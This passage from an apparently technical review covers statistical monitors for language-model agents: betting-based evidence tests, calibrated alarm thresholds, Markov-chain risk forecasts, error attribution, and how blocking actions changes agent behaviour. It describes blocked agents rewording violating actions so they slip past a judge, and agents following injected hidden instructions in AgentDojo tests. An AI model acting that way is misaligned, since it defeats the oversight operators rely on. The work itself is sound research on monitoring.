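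The gambler also has to guess how often the judge flags steps in a bad run, so *Limits of Statistical Assurance* divides the starting money evenly among bets on many possible rates. The total is still fair because it is an average of fair games. If the gambler puts 50 cents on a rate of 20% and 50 cents on a rate of 50%, two flags in a row are enough for an alarm, because the total is then 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 100 = $58.

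### The cost of a guarantee for runs of any length

In the original example, an alarm level of 20 is stricter than necessary for a 20-step run. Even if every step of a good run has the full 5% chance of a flag, only 1.6% of good runs set off an alarm. If the judge flags each step of a bad run with 20% probability, regardless of earlier flags, the monitor catches 53% of bad runs.

de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, derived a formula for the unused part of the allowance. For an alarm level $b$ and a horizon of $H$ steps,

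$$\frac{1}{b} - \Pr(\text{false alarm within } H \text{ steps}) = \frac{V + D + R}{b}.$$

Here $V$ is the average amount by which the wealth overshoots $b$, $D$ is the average loss from bets that are worse than fair, and $R$ is the average wealth left in runs that end without an alarm. In the example, overshoot accounts for 1.1 of the 3.4 unused percentage points, because a third flag in a row raises the evidence from 16 directly to 64. The other 2.3 points come from runs that end before the evidence reaches 20.

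A team that knows no run will exceed 20 steps can lower the alarm level to 9. The false alarm rate is then at most 4.8%, and the monitor catches 67% of bad runs instead of 53%. De la Peña and colleagues report a similar gain in an example with a weaker signal and 150 observations, where lowering the level from 20 to 13.2 raised detection from 64% to 71%. The guarantee for the lower level no longer holds if monitoring continues past the planned maximum length.

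Simulation can give the wrong level because the average depends on rare good runs with very large wealth. In another of their examples, the correct level was 16.66, but simply counting alarms in two million simulated runs gave 14.29.

Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, avoid this problem by using real or simulated good runs. They record the largest wealth in each run and rank these values to set the alarm level, as the conformal rule does with raw scores. The guarantee comes from exchangeability, so it doesn't require knowing how the wealth behaves. It is an average guarantee for a fixed horizon, and it needs good runs for calibration, whereas a level of $1/\alpha$ needs none.

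### E-valuator

Nobody knows the true odds for a language-model agent, so they have to be learned from data. E-valuator, the method developed by Sadhuka and colleagues, does this with all the scores the judge has given so far. Its ideal measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{bad}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_{\text{good}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)},$$

which compares how likely this sequence of scores is in failing runs and in successful ones. The multipliers of 4 and 0.84 above are simple likelihood ratios. The bets are fair because the average multiplier for the next score $s$ in a good run is

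$$\int \frac{p_{\text{bad}}(s \mid \text{past})}{p_{\text{good}}(s \mid \text{past})}\, p_{\text{good}}(s \mid \text{past})\, ds = \int p_{\text{bad}}(s \mid \text{past})\, ds = 1.$$

The likelihood ratio is also the best bet in the sense that no other e-process has a higher average logarithm of wealth in bad runs.

The distribution of a whole sequence of scores is hard to estimate, but Bayes' rule offers a way around it:

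$$M_t = \frac{\Pr(\text{bad} \mid S_1,\dots,S_t)}{\Pr(\text{good} \mid S_1,\dots,S_t)} \times \frac{\Pr(\text{good})}{\Pr(\text{bad})}.$$

For each step number, e-valuator trains a classifier to predict from the scores so far whether the run will fail. Logistic regression was enough in the experiments. If 60% of the runs in the data are good and the classifier gives the current run a 90% chance of failing, the evidence is (0.9/0.1) × (0.6/0.4) = 13.5.

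Ville's guarantee no longer holds when the ratio is estimated, because small errors in the odds can let the gambler make money in good runs. Suppose that in the flag example the true chance of a flag in a good run is 8% instead of 5%. The gambler then gains about 9% per step on average. After 20 steps the average wealth is about €6 instead of €1, and 6.4% of good runs have set off an alarm. The problem gets worse as runs get longer. E-valuator also uses a separate classifier for its estimates at each step, and nothing ensures that these estimates together define a fair game.

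E-valuator therefore sets its alarm level from data instead of using $1/\alpha$. It trains the classifiers on half of its labelled runs, then sets the level by applying the PAC rule to the largest evidence in each good run from the second half. The resulting false alarm bound holds for any way of scoring a run, so bad estimates only make the monitor less effective. But the bound does need enough data. To get an average false alarm rate of at most 5%, Sadhuka and colleagues set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%, which requires at least 116 good runs in the second half alone.

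The second factor in the formula is the same for every run and step, so once calibration sets the alarm level, only the classifier's output determines whether an alarm is raised. The calibrated version therefore has less to do with betting than its name suggests. In effect, e-valuator trains a second judge on the first judge's scores and applies a calibrated threshold to the second judge's output.

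Chen and colleagues also use betting, but their method learns the intervention rule and establishes its error rates on the same runs, without splitting the data. They prove PAC bounds for both false alarms and misses, and an error budget sets the trade-off between them.

### How well e-valuator works

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets with three agents, and none of the judges that scored the agents was very good. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 judged them by writing a probability of success after each call. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step, and its scores came from a process reward model, which is trained to grade individual reasoning steps.

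| Dataset | Task | Agent | Judge's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | OctoTools | 0.70 |
| MATH | Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-part questions | Aviary | 0.65 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics | Aviary | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 |

E-valuator's measured false alarm rate stayed within the limit on all six datasets and at every limit tested. Among the methods that kept within the limit, none caught more failing runs. With a limit of 40% on HotpotQA, the results were:

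| Method | False alarm rate | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, Ville-type level | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, PAC threshold | 12% | 36% |

The Ville-type method in the second row used a level of $1/\alpha$ until the last step, where it multiplied the level by a random number between 0 and 1 to catch more failures. This would be valid with the true likelihood ratio, but the method used an estimated ratio and exceeded the limit on four of the six datasets. In this example, it exceeded the limit only slightly.

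Another rival method stopped a run when its calibrated chance of success fell below α, but calibration of this kind does not bound the rate of false alarms. Suppose a calibrated judge gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. Stopping every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the runs that were going to succeed.

E-valuator also tended to raise alarms sooner than the other methods. On MATH, with a limit of 30%, it halted failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for every other method. AIME was the only dataset where it was no faster than the PAC threshold on raw scores. However, many of the alarms on MATH came right after the first step, when there was hardly any evidence. The monitor may partly have been detecting hard problems, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found with other monitors.

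The savings from stopping early were modest. On MATH, e-valuator kept 86% of the agent's correct answers while using 84% of the tokens (the pieces of text a model generates). Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the correct answers for the same number of tokens. The paper's best result, on one dataset, was 90% of the original accuracy for 80% of the tokens. Many of the main comparisons also use limits of 30% or 40%, much higher than most operators would accept.

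### One threshold or accumulated evidence

Schirmer and colleagues compared e-valuator with a single threshold on the judge's latest score. They set this threshold either by conformal risk control or by a PAC rule. They also tested e-valuator with the calibrated alarm level and with the uncalibrated level of $1/\alpha$.

In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems from MATH and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The judge was a process reward model built for mathematics. All the calibrated monitors met their false alarm limits, but the uncalibrated e-valuator exceeded its limit for Mistral at the 5% and 10% settings. One would expect this failure from an estimated ratio, and it happened at the strict settings that matter most in practice.

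With PAC calibration, the single threshold and e-valuator caught about the same share of wrong solutions. The conformal threshold caught more than the PAC threshold, as expected from its weaker guarantee. Both single thresholds raised alarms about halfway through the solution on average, and e-valuator raised them much later.

This seems to contradict Sadhuka and colleagues, who found e-valuator faster, but the experiments differ in several ways. Schirmer and colleagues had a stronger judge, so one bad score was often enough. They also averaged the delay only over the wrong solutions each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches harder cases near the end looks slower, even if it is just as quick on the easy ones. The result is good evidence that a simple threshold can be fast, but weaker evidence that e-valuator is slow on the same runs.

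The researchers also monitored for harmful output. On FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, they used a judge trained to recognise harm while a reply was still being written, and the single thresholds caught nearly all harmful replies. On a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, as the judge. The calibrated e-valuator caught the most harmful conversations there, but still fewer than 80%.

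The choice of judge mattered more than the choice between these methods. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics judge with a measure of Mistral's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no computation, the detection rate at a 30% false alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50%.

The papers disagree about whether e-valuator can limit misses. Schirmer and colleagues say it can control only false alarms, while Sadhuka and colleagues suggest swapping the roles of good and bad runs. The swapped test collects evidence that a run is good and limits the chance of wrongly clearing a bad one. But it can flag an uncleared run only at the end, which is too late for many purposes. It is simpler to keep the evidence as it is and calibrate the alarm level on bad runs, as in the previous section with raw scores.

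A single threshold works better when one step can cause the harm and the judge can recognise that step. In the flag example, the email with the employee's home address would multiply the evidence by at most 4, so it could never set off an alarm on its own. A finer likelihood ratio could give a very suspicious email a multiplier above 20, but only if the training data contained enough such emails. A single threshold also needs no training data for classifiers and is easier to apply to runs of unusual length.

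Accumulated evidence is more useful when the judge is weak and failures develop gradually, for example when an agent keeps searching in the wrong place. Each score then means little by itself, and the same score may be normal at step 2 but worrying at step 15. E-valuator can learn such patterns from a few hundred labelled runs, whereas a fixed threshold does not account for them. With only 100 labelled runs, E-valuator's results on MATH varied much more.

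The uncalibrated level of $1/\alpha$ is safest when a team can justify the odds without estimating them, for instance because the monitor randomly chooses which steps to check. It is also the only one of these options that requires neither good runs for calibration nor a known horizon. Operators can use the same kind of test across many runs to detect drift.

### Finding the step that went wrong

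After an alarm, someone has to find out where the run went wrong, which may have been long before the alarm. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) look for the decisive error, the earliest error from which the agents can't recover. Judges are bad at identifying the exact step, so the method returns a continuous range of steps that contains it with a chosen probability, such as 80%.

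In the version called left filtration, a judge gives each step a suspicion score. The method then adds up the scores from a given step to the end of the run and divides by the run's length. To calibrate, it computes this value from the decisive error onward in each of $n$ failed runs where people have marked that error. The cut-off is the value with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest.

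In a new failed run, the method starts at the last step and works backwards while the total stays within the cut-off. Suppose a run has ten steps, the cut-off is 0.13, and the last five steps have suspicion scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The total from step 7 onward is 1.2/10 = 0.12. Adding step 6 would raise it to 0.14, so the method returns steps 7 to 10.

The stretch includes the decisive error exactly when the total from that error onward is within the cut-off. If the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, this happens with probability at least $1-\alpha$, by the usual ranking argument. Right filtration works the same way from the other end, returning the beginning of the run. Two-way filtration returns the overlap of an initial stretch and a final stretch, with a cut-off calibrated for both together.

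The main test on real failures used Who&When, a collection of 184 runs by multi-agent systems in which people had marked the decisive error. Most of the errors occurred early in the run, so right filtration worked best. At 80% coverage, it excluded only 31% of the steps on average, so a person would still have to read more than two thirds of the run.

Results were better on mathematics problems where Feng and colleagues had inserted errors and then selected runs with errors in a particular third of the run. By choosing the method that suited the errors' location, they could exclude roughly 50% to 70% of the steps. But the quality of the judge made little difference. When errors were concentrated near the start of one multi-agent system's runs, right filtration excluded 64% of steps using GPT-4o-mini and 65% using a specially trained model. GPT-4o-mini was no better than guessing at finding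 the error, while the trained model named the right step 73% of the time.

Feng and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the method works with a cheap judge. But it also suggests that the stretch depends mostly on where errors usually occur and much less on what happened in the run. Their results on MATH, where they placed errors at random, also suggest this. There, always returning the last 80% of a run would have about 80% coverage and exclude 20% of the steps, while left filtration excluded 18% to 19%, even with the trained judge.

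An automated system can also use the stretch to decide where to restart. Feng and colleagues returned failed runs to the first step of the stretch and gave the agents a record of the failed attempt. Depending on where the errors were, 68% to 77% of the tasks then succeeded, compared with 67% to 76% when the agents restarted from the single most suspicious step. These differences are within the margin of error. With left filtration, the agents had to redo 90% of their steps when errors were early.

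The coverage guarantee applies to complete runs that are known to have failed. An alarm at step 9 interrupts a run that may have been good, in which case there is no decisive error to find. Even a bad run would be shorter than the calibration runs and lack the later steps that would have shown the error's effects. A team using the method after alarms should therefore calibrate it on failed runs cut off where the monitor would have stopped them. Restarting also requires restoring the system's earlier state, which is possible for a file with a backup but not for an email the assistant has already sent.

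## Forecasting violations with a model learned from past runs

A monitor can also estimate from a run's current state how likely the run is to end in a violation. To build one, a team describes each moment of a run by a few true-or-false facts, counts how often one combination of facts followed another in past runs, and uses the counts to compute the chance of ever reaching a forbidden combination.

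Suppose the email assistant can be in four states. It is "idle" when it has no draft to an unapproved address, "risky" when it has one, "unsafe" once it has sent personal data to such an address, and "done" when it has finished safely. In past runs, it went from idle to risky 20% of the time and finished the other 80%. From risky, it went to unsafe 25% of the time and back to idle 75%. If $x$ is the chance of ever reaching unsafe from idle and $y$ is the chance from risky, then

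$$x = 0.2y, \qquad y = 0.25 + 0.75x.$$

Substituting gives $x = 0.05 + 0.15x$, so $x$ is 0.05/0.85, or 5.9%, and $y$ is 29.4%. The risk from the risky state is above 25% because an assistant that returns to idle may become risky again. A monitor that requires a 90% chance of staying safe does nothing in the idle state, where the chance is 94.1%, and intervenes in the risky state, where it is 70.6%.

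This model is a Markov chain, which means the next state depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there. For larger chains, a program called a probabilistic model checker sets up and solves the equations.

### ProbGuard

ProbGuard, which Wang and Wei developed with two colleagues, uses this method to monitor household robots and self-driving cars. In one example, a robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. ProbGuard tracks whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. These three yes-or-no conditions give at most eight states, and the developer removes any that are impossible.

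Plain counting has a weakness when data are scarce. If the email assistant has been in risky 30 times and never gone on to unsafe, the counts put that transition at zero and the forecast risk is zero too. ProbGuard therefore smooths the counts. If $n_i$ is the number of recorded transitions out of state $i$, $n_{ij}$ the number that went to state $j$, and $k_i$ the number of possible next states, the estimate is

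$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + c}{n_i + k_i c}.$$

ProbGuard sets $c$ to 1, so the chance of going from risky to unsafe becomes 1/32, or 3.1%. Transitions that the developer has ruled out, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision, keep a probability of zero. For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard combines the chain with a rule automaton that counts down the remaining time.

During a run, the monitor looks up the chance of staying safe from the current state. If that chance is below a threshold θ, the monitor can halt the agent or add a warning to its prompt that names the rule, the current state and the predicted transition, so that the agent can reconsider.

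### How many runs an accurate forecast needs

Tiny errors in the transition probabilities can cause large errors in the forecast. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a chain that rarely leaves one state. Suppose that at each step an assistant has a 99.8% chance of continuing to wait for a reply, a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule and a 0.1% chance of finishing safely. Its risk of eventually breaking a rule is 50%. If the learned chain has 0.05% and 0.15% for the last two probabilities, each is off by only 0.05 percentage points, but the forecast is 25%.

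The paper measures this sensitivity by a number $B$. A state is undecided if the run could still go either way. Each undecided state has some chance of leading out of the undecided states in one step, and $B$ is 1 divided by the smallest of these chances. (If the smallest chance is zero, the definition allows more steps and replaces the 1 with the number of steps.) If the estimated probabilities out of each state are off by at most $\eta$ in total, the forecast is off by less than $B\eta$. The waiting assistant has $B = 1/0.002 = 500$. In the chain with idle and risky, the smallest chance is the 25% from risky, so $B$ is 4.

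ProbGuard's PAC guarantee rests on this result. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the forecasts are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth if the number of recorded transitions out of every state $i$ satisfies

$$n_i \ge \left(\tfrac{11}{10}B\right)^2 \cdot \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|S|}{\delta} \cdot \max_j\left[\tfrac14 - \left(\left|\tfrac12 - \tfrac{n_{ij}}{n_i}\right| - \tfrac23\varepsilon\right)^2\right].$$

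The factors have separate origins:

- $B$ enters squared because the transition probabilities have to be $B$ times more precise than the forecast, and precision costs data quadratically.
- The 11/10 leaves room for the error that smoothing adds. Bazille and colleagues adjust $c$ to the data so that this error is at most a tenth of the sampling error. ProbGuard's fixed value of 1 meets that condition only once a state has enough visits.
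- $2/\varepsilon^2$ means that halving the tolerated error takes about four times the data.
- The logarithm contains $|S|$, the number of states, because the estimates for all of them have to be accurate at once.
- The last factor is at most 1/4. It is largest for transitions with a probability near one half, which are the hardest to estimate.

With ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the four-state chain needs about 4,250 visits to the risky state. An average run visits that state only 0.235 times, so the team needs about 18,000 runs. Even then, when the forecast for the idle state is 94.1%, the true chance could be as low as 84.1%. To be sure the true chance is above 90%, the team would have to reduce ε to 0.041, which takes about 100,000 runs.

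Estimating the risk at the start of a run takes far fewer recorded runs. Bazille and colleagues prove that a chain learned from unsmoothed counts gives a starting risk exactly equal to the share of recorded runs that failed, so the usual sample size for estimating a share is enough, which here is about 80 runs. But for this purpose the team could have counted the failures without building a chain. A monitor needs the risk partway through a run, where the equality doesn't hold in general.

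### Results and their costs

The household experiments used a simulated robot controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini.

| Response to a bad forecast | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Prompt the robot to reconsider | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

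The strictest setting nearly eliminated unsafe outcomes, but about 87% of runs ended neither unsafely nor successfully, presumably because the monitor halted them. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%. If the monitored runs would have split in the same proportions without the monitor, it missed only 6% of the unsafe runs but halted 82% of those that would have completed. The forecasts did only slightly better than halting 87% of runs at random, which would have left 5.3% unsafe and 7.7% completed.

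Prompting the robot to reconsider was much more useful. Random halting that cut unsafe outcomes to 14% would also cut the completion rate to about 21%, whereas the prompted robot's completion rate was 47.74%. Part of this gain may come from the warnings themselves rather than their timing. A comparison with warnings given at random moments would show how much the forecasts contribute.

For driving, the monitor watched Apollo, a system of neural networks and hand-written control logic that contains no language model. The monitor raised an alarm before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios at every setting. Its false alarm rate on safe drives depended heavily on the threshold.

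| θ | False alarms on safe drives | Warning time before a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds |
| 0.7 | 100% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds |

The 38.66 seconds of warning mean little, because at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. The setting without false alarms is more interesting, but it gave less than a second's warning in three of the seven scenarios. Computing a forecast took about 0.1 seconds, so a warning of 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful.

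### The gap between the theorem and the experiments

ProbGuard learned each of these chains from only 30 runs. By the paper's calculation, the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs with ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%. The experiments are evidence of how the monitor performs, but the PAC guarantee doesn't apply to any of the chains they used. Wang and Wei acknowledge this and explain that they chose a small number of runs to test whether the forecasts are useful when data are limited.

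In the driving chains, a car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, so $B$ is between 10 million and 100 million, and the bound contains $B^2$. ProbGuard therefore drops smoothing in this domain and relies on the theorem about the start of a run, which needs fewer runs (185 to 1,016). That theorem doesn't cover forecasts from later states, which are the ones that trigger alarms, so those forecasts would have no guarantee even with 1,016 runs. With 30 runs, the estimated risk at the start of a run could be off by about 25 percentage points in the worst case, at 95% confidence.

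To account for scarce data, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn a range for each transition probability and have the monitor assume the worst values in those ranges. Suppose the data show only that the assistant goes from idle to risky between 10% and 30% of the time, and from risky to unsafe between 15% and 35%. In the worst case, the risk from idle is then 13.0%, so a monitor that requires 90% safety would intervene there too. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations, but it raises more false alarms until the ranges narrow. The method also allows for states that the monitor can't observe directly, but the developer still has to know what the states are.

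### An agent with memory

Language-model agents reread their own history, which is good reason to doubt the Markov assumption. Suppose the email assistant still goes from idle to risky 20% of the time, but breaks the rule on 20% of its first visits to risky and 53.3% of later ones, perhaps because its abandoned drafts remain in the text it reads. Over all visits to risky, it breaks the rule an average of 25% of the time, so a chain learned from many of its runs is the same as before.

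The chain forecasts a 5.9% risk whenever the assistant is idle. For an assistant that has been in the risky state once and returned to idle, the true risk is 11.8%. A monitor that requires 90% safety should intervene at that point, but it doesn't because the forecast is still 5.9%. Checking the overall failure rate would not reveal the mistake, because 5.9% of runs do fail, as the chain predicts.

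*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two checks that a team should make before trusting a chain. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) first compares the chain with a larger one in which the next state depends on the last two states. It uses the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted probabilities and $L$ is the likelihood of the data. The simpler chain passes if its AIC is lower. The other check compares the predicted and observed numbers of steps that successful runs take. On 15 synthetic datasets in which the next state depended on the last two, the AIC check rejected the simple chain every time and the timing check never did. Together, the checks also accepted all 30 datasets that really came from a simple chain.

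Neither check is likely to catch the assistant with memory. This assistant always enters risky from idle, so looking one state further back doesn't distinguish a first visit from a later one. The distribution of its successful run lengths differs from the chain's prediction by less than one percentage point. The team would have to think to compare first and later visits directly. In 1,000 runs, that comparison would show a clear difference, with about 40 violations in 200 first visits and 19 in 35 later ones.

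It is less clear how far real agents depart from the Markov assumption. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* used only synthetic datasets, which the paper says don't show that real agents are Markov. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) studied whether language models repeat a behaviour during a conversation. The latest turn had by far the strongest influence, but the two turns before it still had some. The experiments by Sinha and colleagues, in which errors in the history caused further errors, also suggest that earlier history matters. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) models this kind of dependence between tasks with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state carries the influence of the past.

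The PAC bound does not protect against a bad choice of facts. It limits the distance between the learned chain and a true chain over the same states, so it assumes that a true chain exists. For the assistant with memory, no chain over these four states is correct, and 100,000 runs would only make the wrong forecast of 5.9% more precise. Adding the fact "has been in risky before" solves the problem here, but each added fact can double the number of states, which leaves less data for each state. The facts can also be wrong, since a judge's mistake about personal data puts the run in the wrong state.

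A team can get a false alarm bound that holds despite these problems by treating the forecast risk as a score and calibrating a PAC threshold on good runs not used to build the chain. However, a chain with few states produces few distinct scores. In the four-state example, 15% of good runs pass through the risky state, so a monitor limited to 5% false alarms can't raise an alarm there and is useless. A 20% limit would let it stop every run that reaches the risky state, given enough calibration runs.

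### Updating the model while the agent works

ProbGuard's chain stays fixed after training, whereas *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) updates its model with each transition and periodically recalculates the forecasts. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of tool from the uncertain result of using it. In the paper's example, AgentGuard follows a program-repair agent through states such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". The operator could then end the run if the chance of success is low or the expected number of further steps is high.

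A Markov decision process separates an agent's choices from their results, so it forecasts a range of risks that depends on what the agent chooses. Suppose that in the risky state the assistant can either ask the user, which leads to a violation 2% of the time, or send the email, which does so 40% of the time. A Markov chain learned from an assistant that does each equally often gives a risk of 21%, while a Markov decision process gives a range from 2% to 40%. A cautious monitor should use the 40%, because the 2% applies only if the assistant always makes the safest choice.

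AgentGuard is a proof of concept. The developer defines its states by hand, and the paper gives neither an error bound nor results on safety. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of states with a decision tree that groups situations by which tool the agent is likely to use next. This needs no labelled outcomes, but two situations that lead to the same next tool can carry very different risks.

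Koohestani and colleagues tested TriCEGAR on a simple agent that reads and writes files, using 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 with planted anomalies. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but the check on balance also produced many false alarms. They attribute these to states that group different behaviours together, and the step that would split such states is unfinished. TriCEGAR doesn't smooth its counts. This helps it detect anomalies because new behaviour stands out, but a forecast based on the same counts would assign zero probability to a violation that has never happened.

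Continually updating the forecasting model helps when an agent's behaviour changes, but it makes calibration harder. A threshold calibrated on one version's forecasts has no guarantee when used with the next version, which may score the same situation differently. A team that wants to keep the guarantee while adapting to new behaviour could update the model on a schedule and recalibrate the threshold on fresh runs after each update.

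## When blocking an action changes what the agent does next

Fresh runs are useful for recalibration only if the agent keeps behaving the same way after the new threshold takes effect. But a blocked agent may do things it never does in unmonitored runs, and the agent may also change between runs because its developers retrain it or it remembers earlier work. Unlike new tools or new users, both changes come from within the system, so a team can measure or limit them in advance.

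### Ending the run or blocking one step

A team can calibrate on unmonitored runs if the monitor ends the run at its first alarm. Until that alarm, the monitor doesn't change what the agent reads, so the agent acts as it would without one. Each unmonitored log therefore shows whether and when a given threshold would have raised an alarm. If the threshold λ is 0.6 and the email assistant's first score above it is the 0.71 at step 14, the monitored run stops there, even though the unmonitored log continues to step 20.

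This argument assumes that the agent doesn't react to the mere presence of a monitor. It would fail if the agent's prompt mentioned the monitor, or if scoring slowed the tools so much that some calls timed out. The argument also covers only one run at a time. A user whose run was stopped may rephrase the request and try again, and the calibration logs contain no second attempts.

If the monitor blocks the email and lets the assistant carry on, the log is reliable only up to step 14. After that, it records what the assistant did after the email was sent, but the monitored assistant has just learned that the email wasn't sent. The false alarm rate and the miss rate for whole runs still apply, provided "good" and "bad" refer to how the run would have gone without a monitor, because both rates depend only on whether there is a first alarm. But we can't tell from the log how many more actions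 the monitor will block, how many tasks the assistant will complete, or how often a violation will get through after the first block.

### Two agents with identical logs

Ray proves that collecting more logs cannot close this gap. In one example, two agents, A and B, each take two steps, and a judge gives every action the same score. The first action is a violation with probability $q$. If the monitor allows it, the second action is always harmless. If the monitor blocks it, A's second action is still harmless, but B takes a new action, which is a violation with probability $p$.

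Unmonitored runs never contain a block, so A and B produce identical logs and identical scores. With $q$ at 10% and $p$ at 30%, the share of unsafe runs is:

| What the monitor does | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Allows both actions | 10% | 10% |
| Blocks only the first | 0% | 30% |
| Blocks both | 0% | 0% |

Blocking the first action makes A safe and B three times as dangerous as with no monitor. To prevent every violation, the monitor has to block the first action of either agent, since the scores don't help it choose. With A, it can then stop, and it blocks an average of $1-q = 0.9$ harmless actions per run. With B, it must also block the second action, which raises the average to $(1-q)+(1-p) = 1.6$.

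A method that uses only unmonitored runs and judge scores receives the same data from A and B, so it must give the same answer for both, although the right answers are 0.9 and 1.6. No such method can therefore be right for every system in a class that contains both, which is the impossibility result. Real agents may not behave like B, but a team can find out only by blocking actions and observing what the agent does next.

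Ray's guarantee for single steps, which calibrates the miss rate per violation to α/H, can still hold when the monitor blocks actions. Suppose an agent rewords a blocked email and submits it up to five times, and the judge has an independent 10% chance of missing each version. The chance that a version gets through is 41%, which is within the 50% that the union bound allows. However, the guarantee requires the reworded emails to be exchangeable with the violations in the calibration set. Exchangeability is doubtful if the agent has just read why the monitor blocked the previous version, because its next attempt may well score lower.

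### Planning for the agent's reaction

A team that knows how the agent reacts to a block can calculate the best possible monitor. Ray does this with a controlled model, in which the probabilities of what happens next depend on whether the monitor allowed or blocked the last action. The model has four ingredients:

- The state contains everything that affects the rest of the run, including the environment, the agent's memory and whether a violation has already taken effect.
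- The belief is the probability the monitor assigns to each possible state, given everything it has seen and decided so far.
- The cost is the average number of harmless actions the monitor blocks in a run.
- The risk is the probability that a violation ever takes effect, which must be at most α.

Let $m_t(b,d)$ be the probability that the monitor has belief $b$ at step $t$ and makes decision $d$, which is either "allow" or "block". The best monitor solves

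$$\min_m \sum_{t,b,d} m_t(b,d)\,c_t(b,d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t,b,d} m_t(b,d)\,r_t(b,d) \le \alpha,$$

where $c_t$ and $r_t$ are the cost and risk at that step. Further equations make sure that the probabilities at one step lead to those at the next. This is a linear program, so standard software can solve it if the number of states is manageable. The solution needs at most two fixed policies, with a random draw at the start of each run to choose between them.

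The solution also shows how feedback changes the decision to block. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the proposed action is a violation, $w$ the cost of blocking a harmless action and $\mu$ the price the program puts on a violation. The monitor should block when

$$\mu p_t - w(1-p_t) \ge \Gamma_t.$$

Here $\Gamma_t$ is the expected loss from later blocks and violations if the monitor blocks the current action, minus the expected loss if it approves the action. If blocking has no later consequences, $\Gamma_t$ is zero and the rule reduces to a threshold on $p_t$. If a blocked agent tends to try something worse, $\Gamma_t$ is positive and the monitor should let more borderline actions through.

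Ray's numerical example has two steps. The first proposal gets a high score 40% of the time and a low score 60%. It is a violation 80% of the time when the score is high and 20% when the score is low. If the monitor allows the first proposal, the run ends. If the monitor blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score of 0.2. The second proposal is a violation 60% of the time after a blocked high score and 2% after a blocked low score.

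Without a monitor, 44% of runs are unsafe. Replaying a threshold that blocks only high scores over the unmonitored logs would suggest a risk of 12%, because it would have stopped every high-scoring violation. The real risk is 36%, since many of the blocked agents come back with a violation that scores low. To get the risk down to 5%, the monitor has to block more, and the cost depends on what it remembers:

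| What the monitor can use | Harmless actions blocked per run |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0.551 |
| The current score and the step number | 0.863 |
| The current score, with one fixed threshold | 1.137 |

A monitor with the full history can block the second proposal if the first scored high and allow it if the first scored low. The best policy does this, and in about 35% of runs it also allows a low-scoring first proposal. A monitor that doesn't keep the first score can't distinguish these two cases, so it blocks many harmless second proposals.

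The probabilities in this example are invented. For a real agent, a team would have to define the states and estimate how the agent reacts to a block in each state, which again requires runs that contain blocks. A more modest practical lesson is that a monitor should keep a record of what it has blocked and apply stricter scrutiny to the next proposal if the last one looked bad.

### What happened when Ray switched the monitor on

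Ray also tested blocking on a real agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model exposed to AgentDojo's hidden instructions. One monitor used a 3-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.5, and the other a 7-billion-parameter judge with a threshold of 0.7. Both dropped suspicious calls and let the agent continue. Each condition had 949 episodes.

| Monitor | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
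|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

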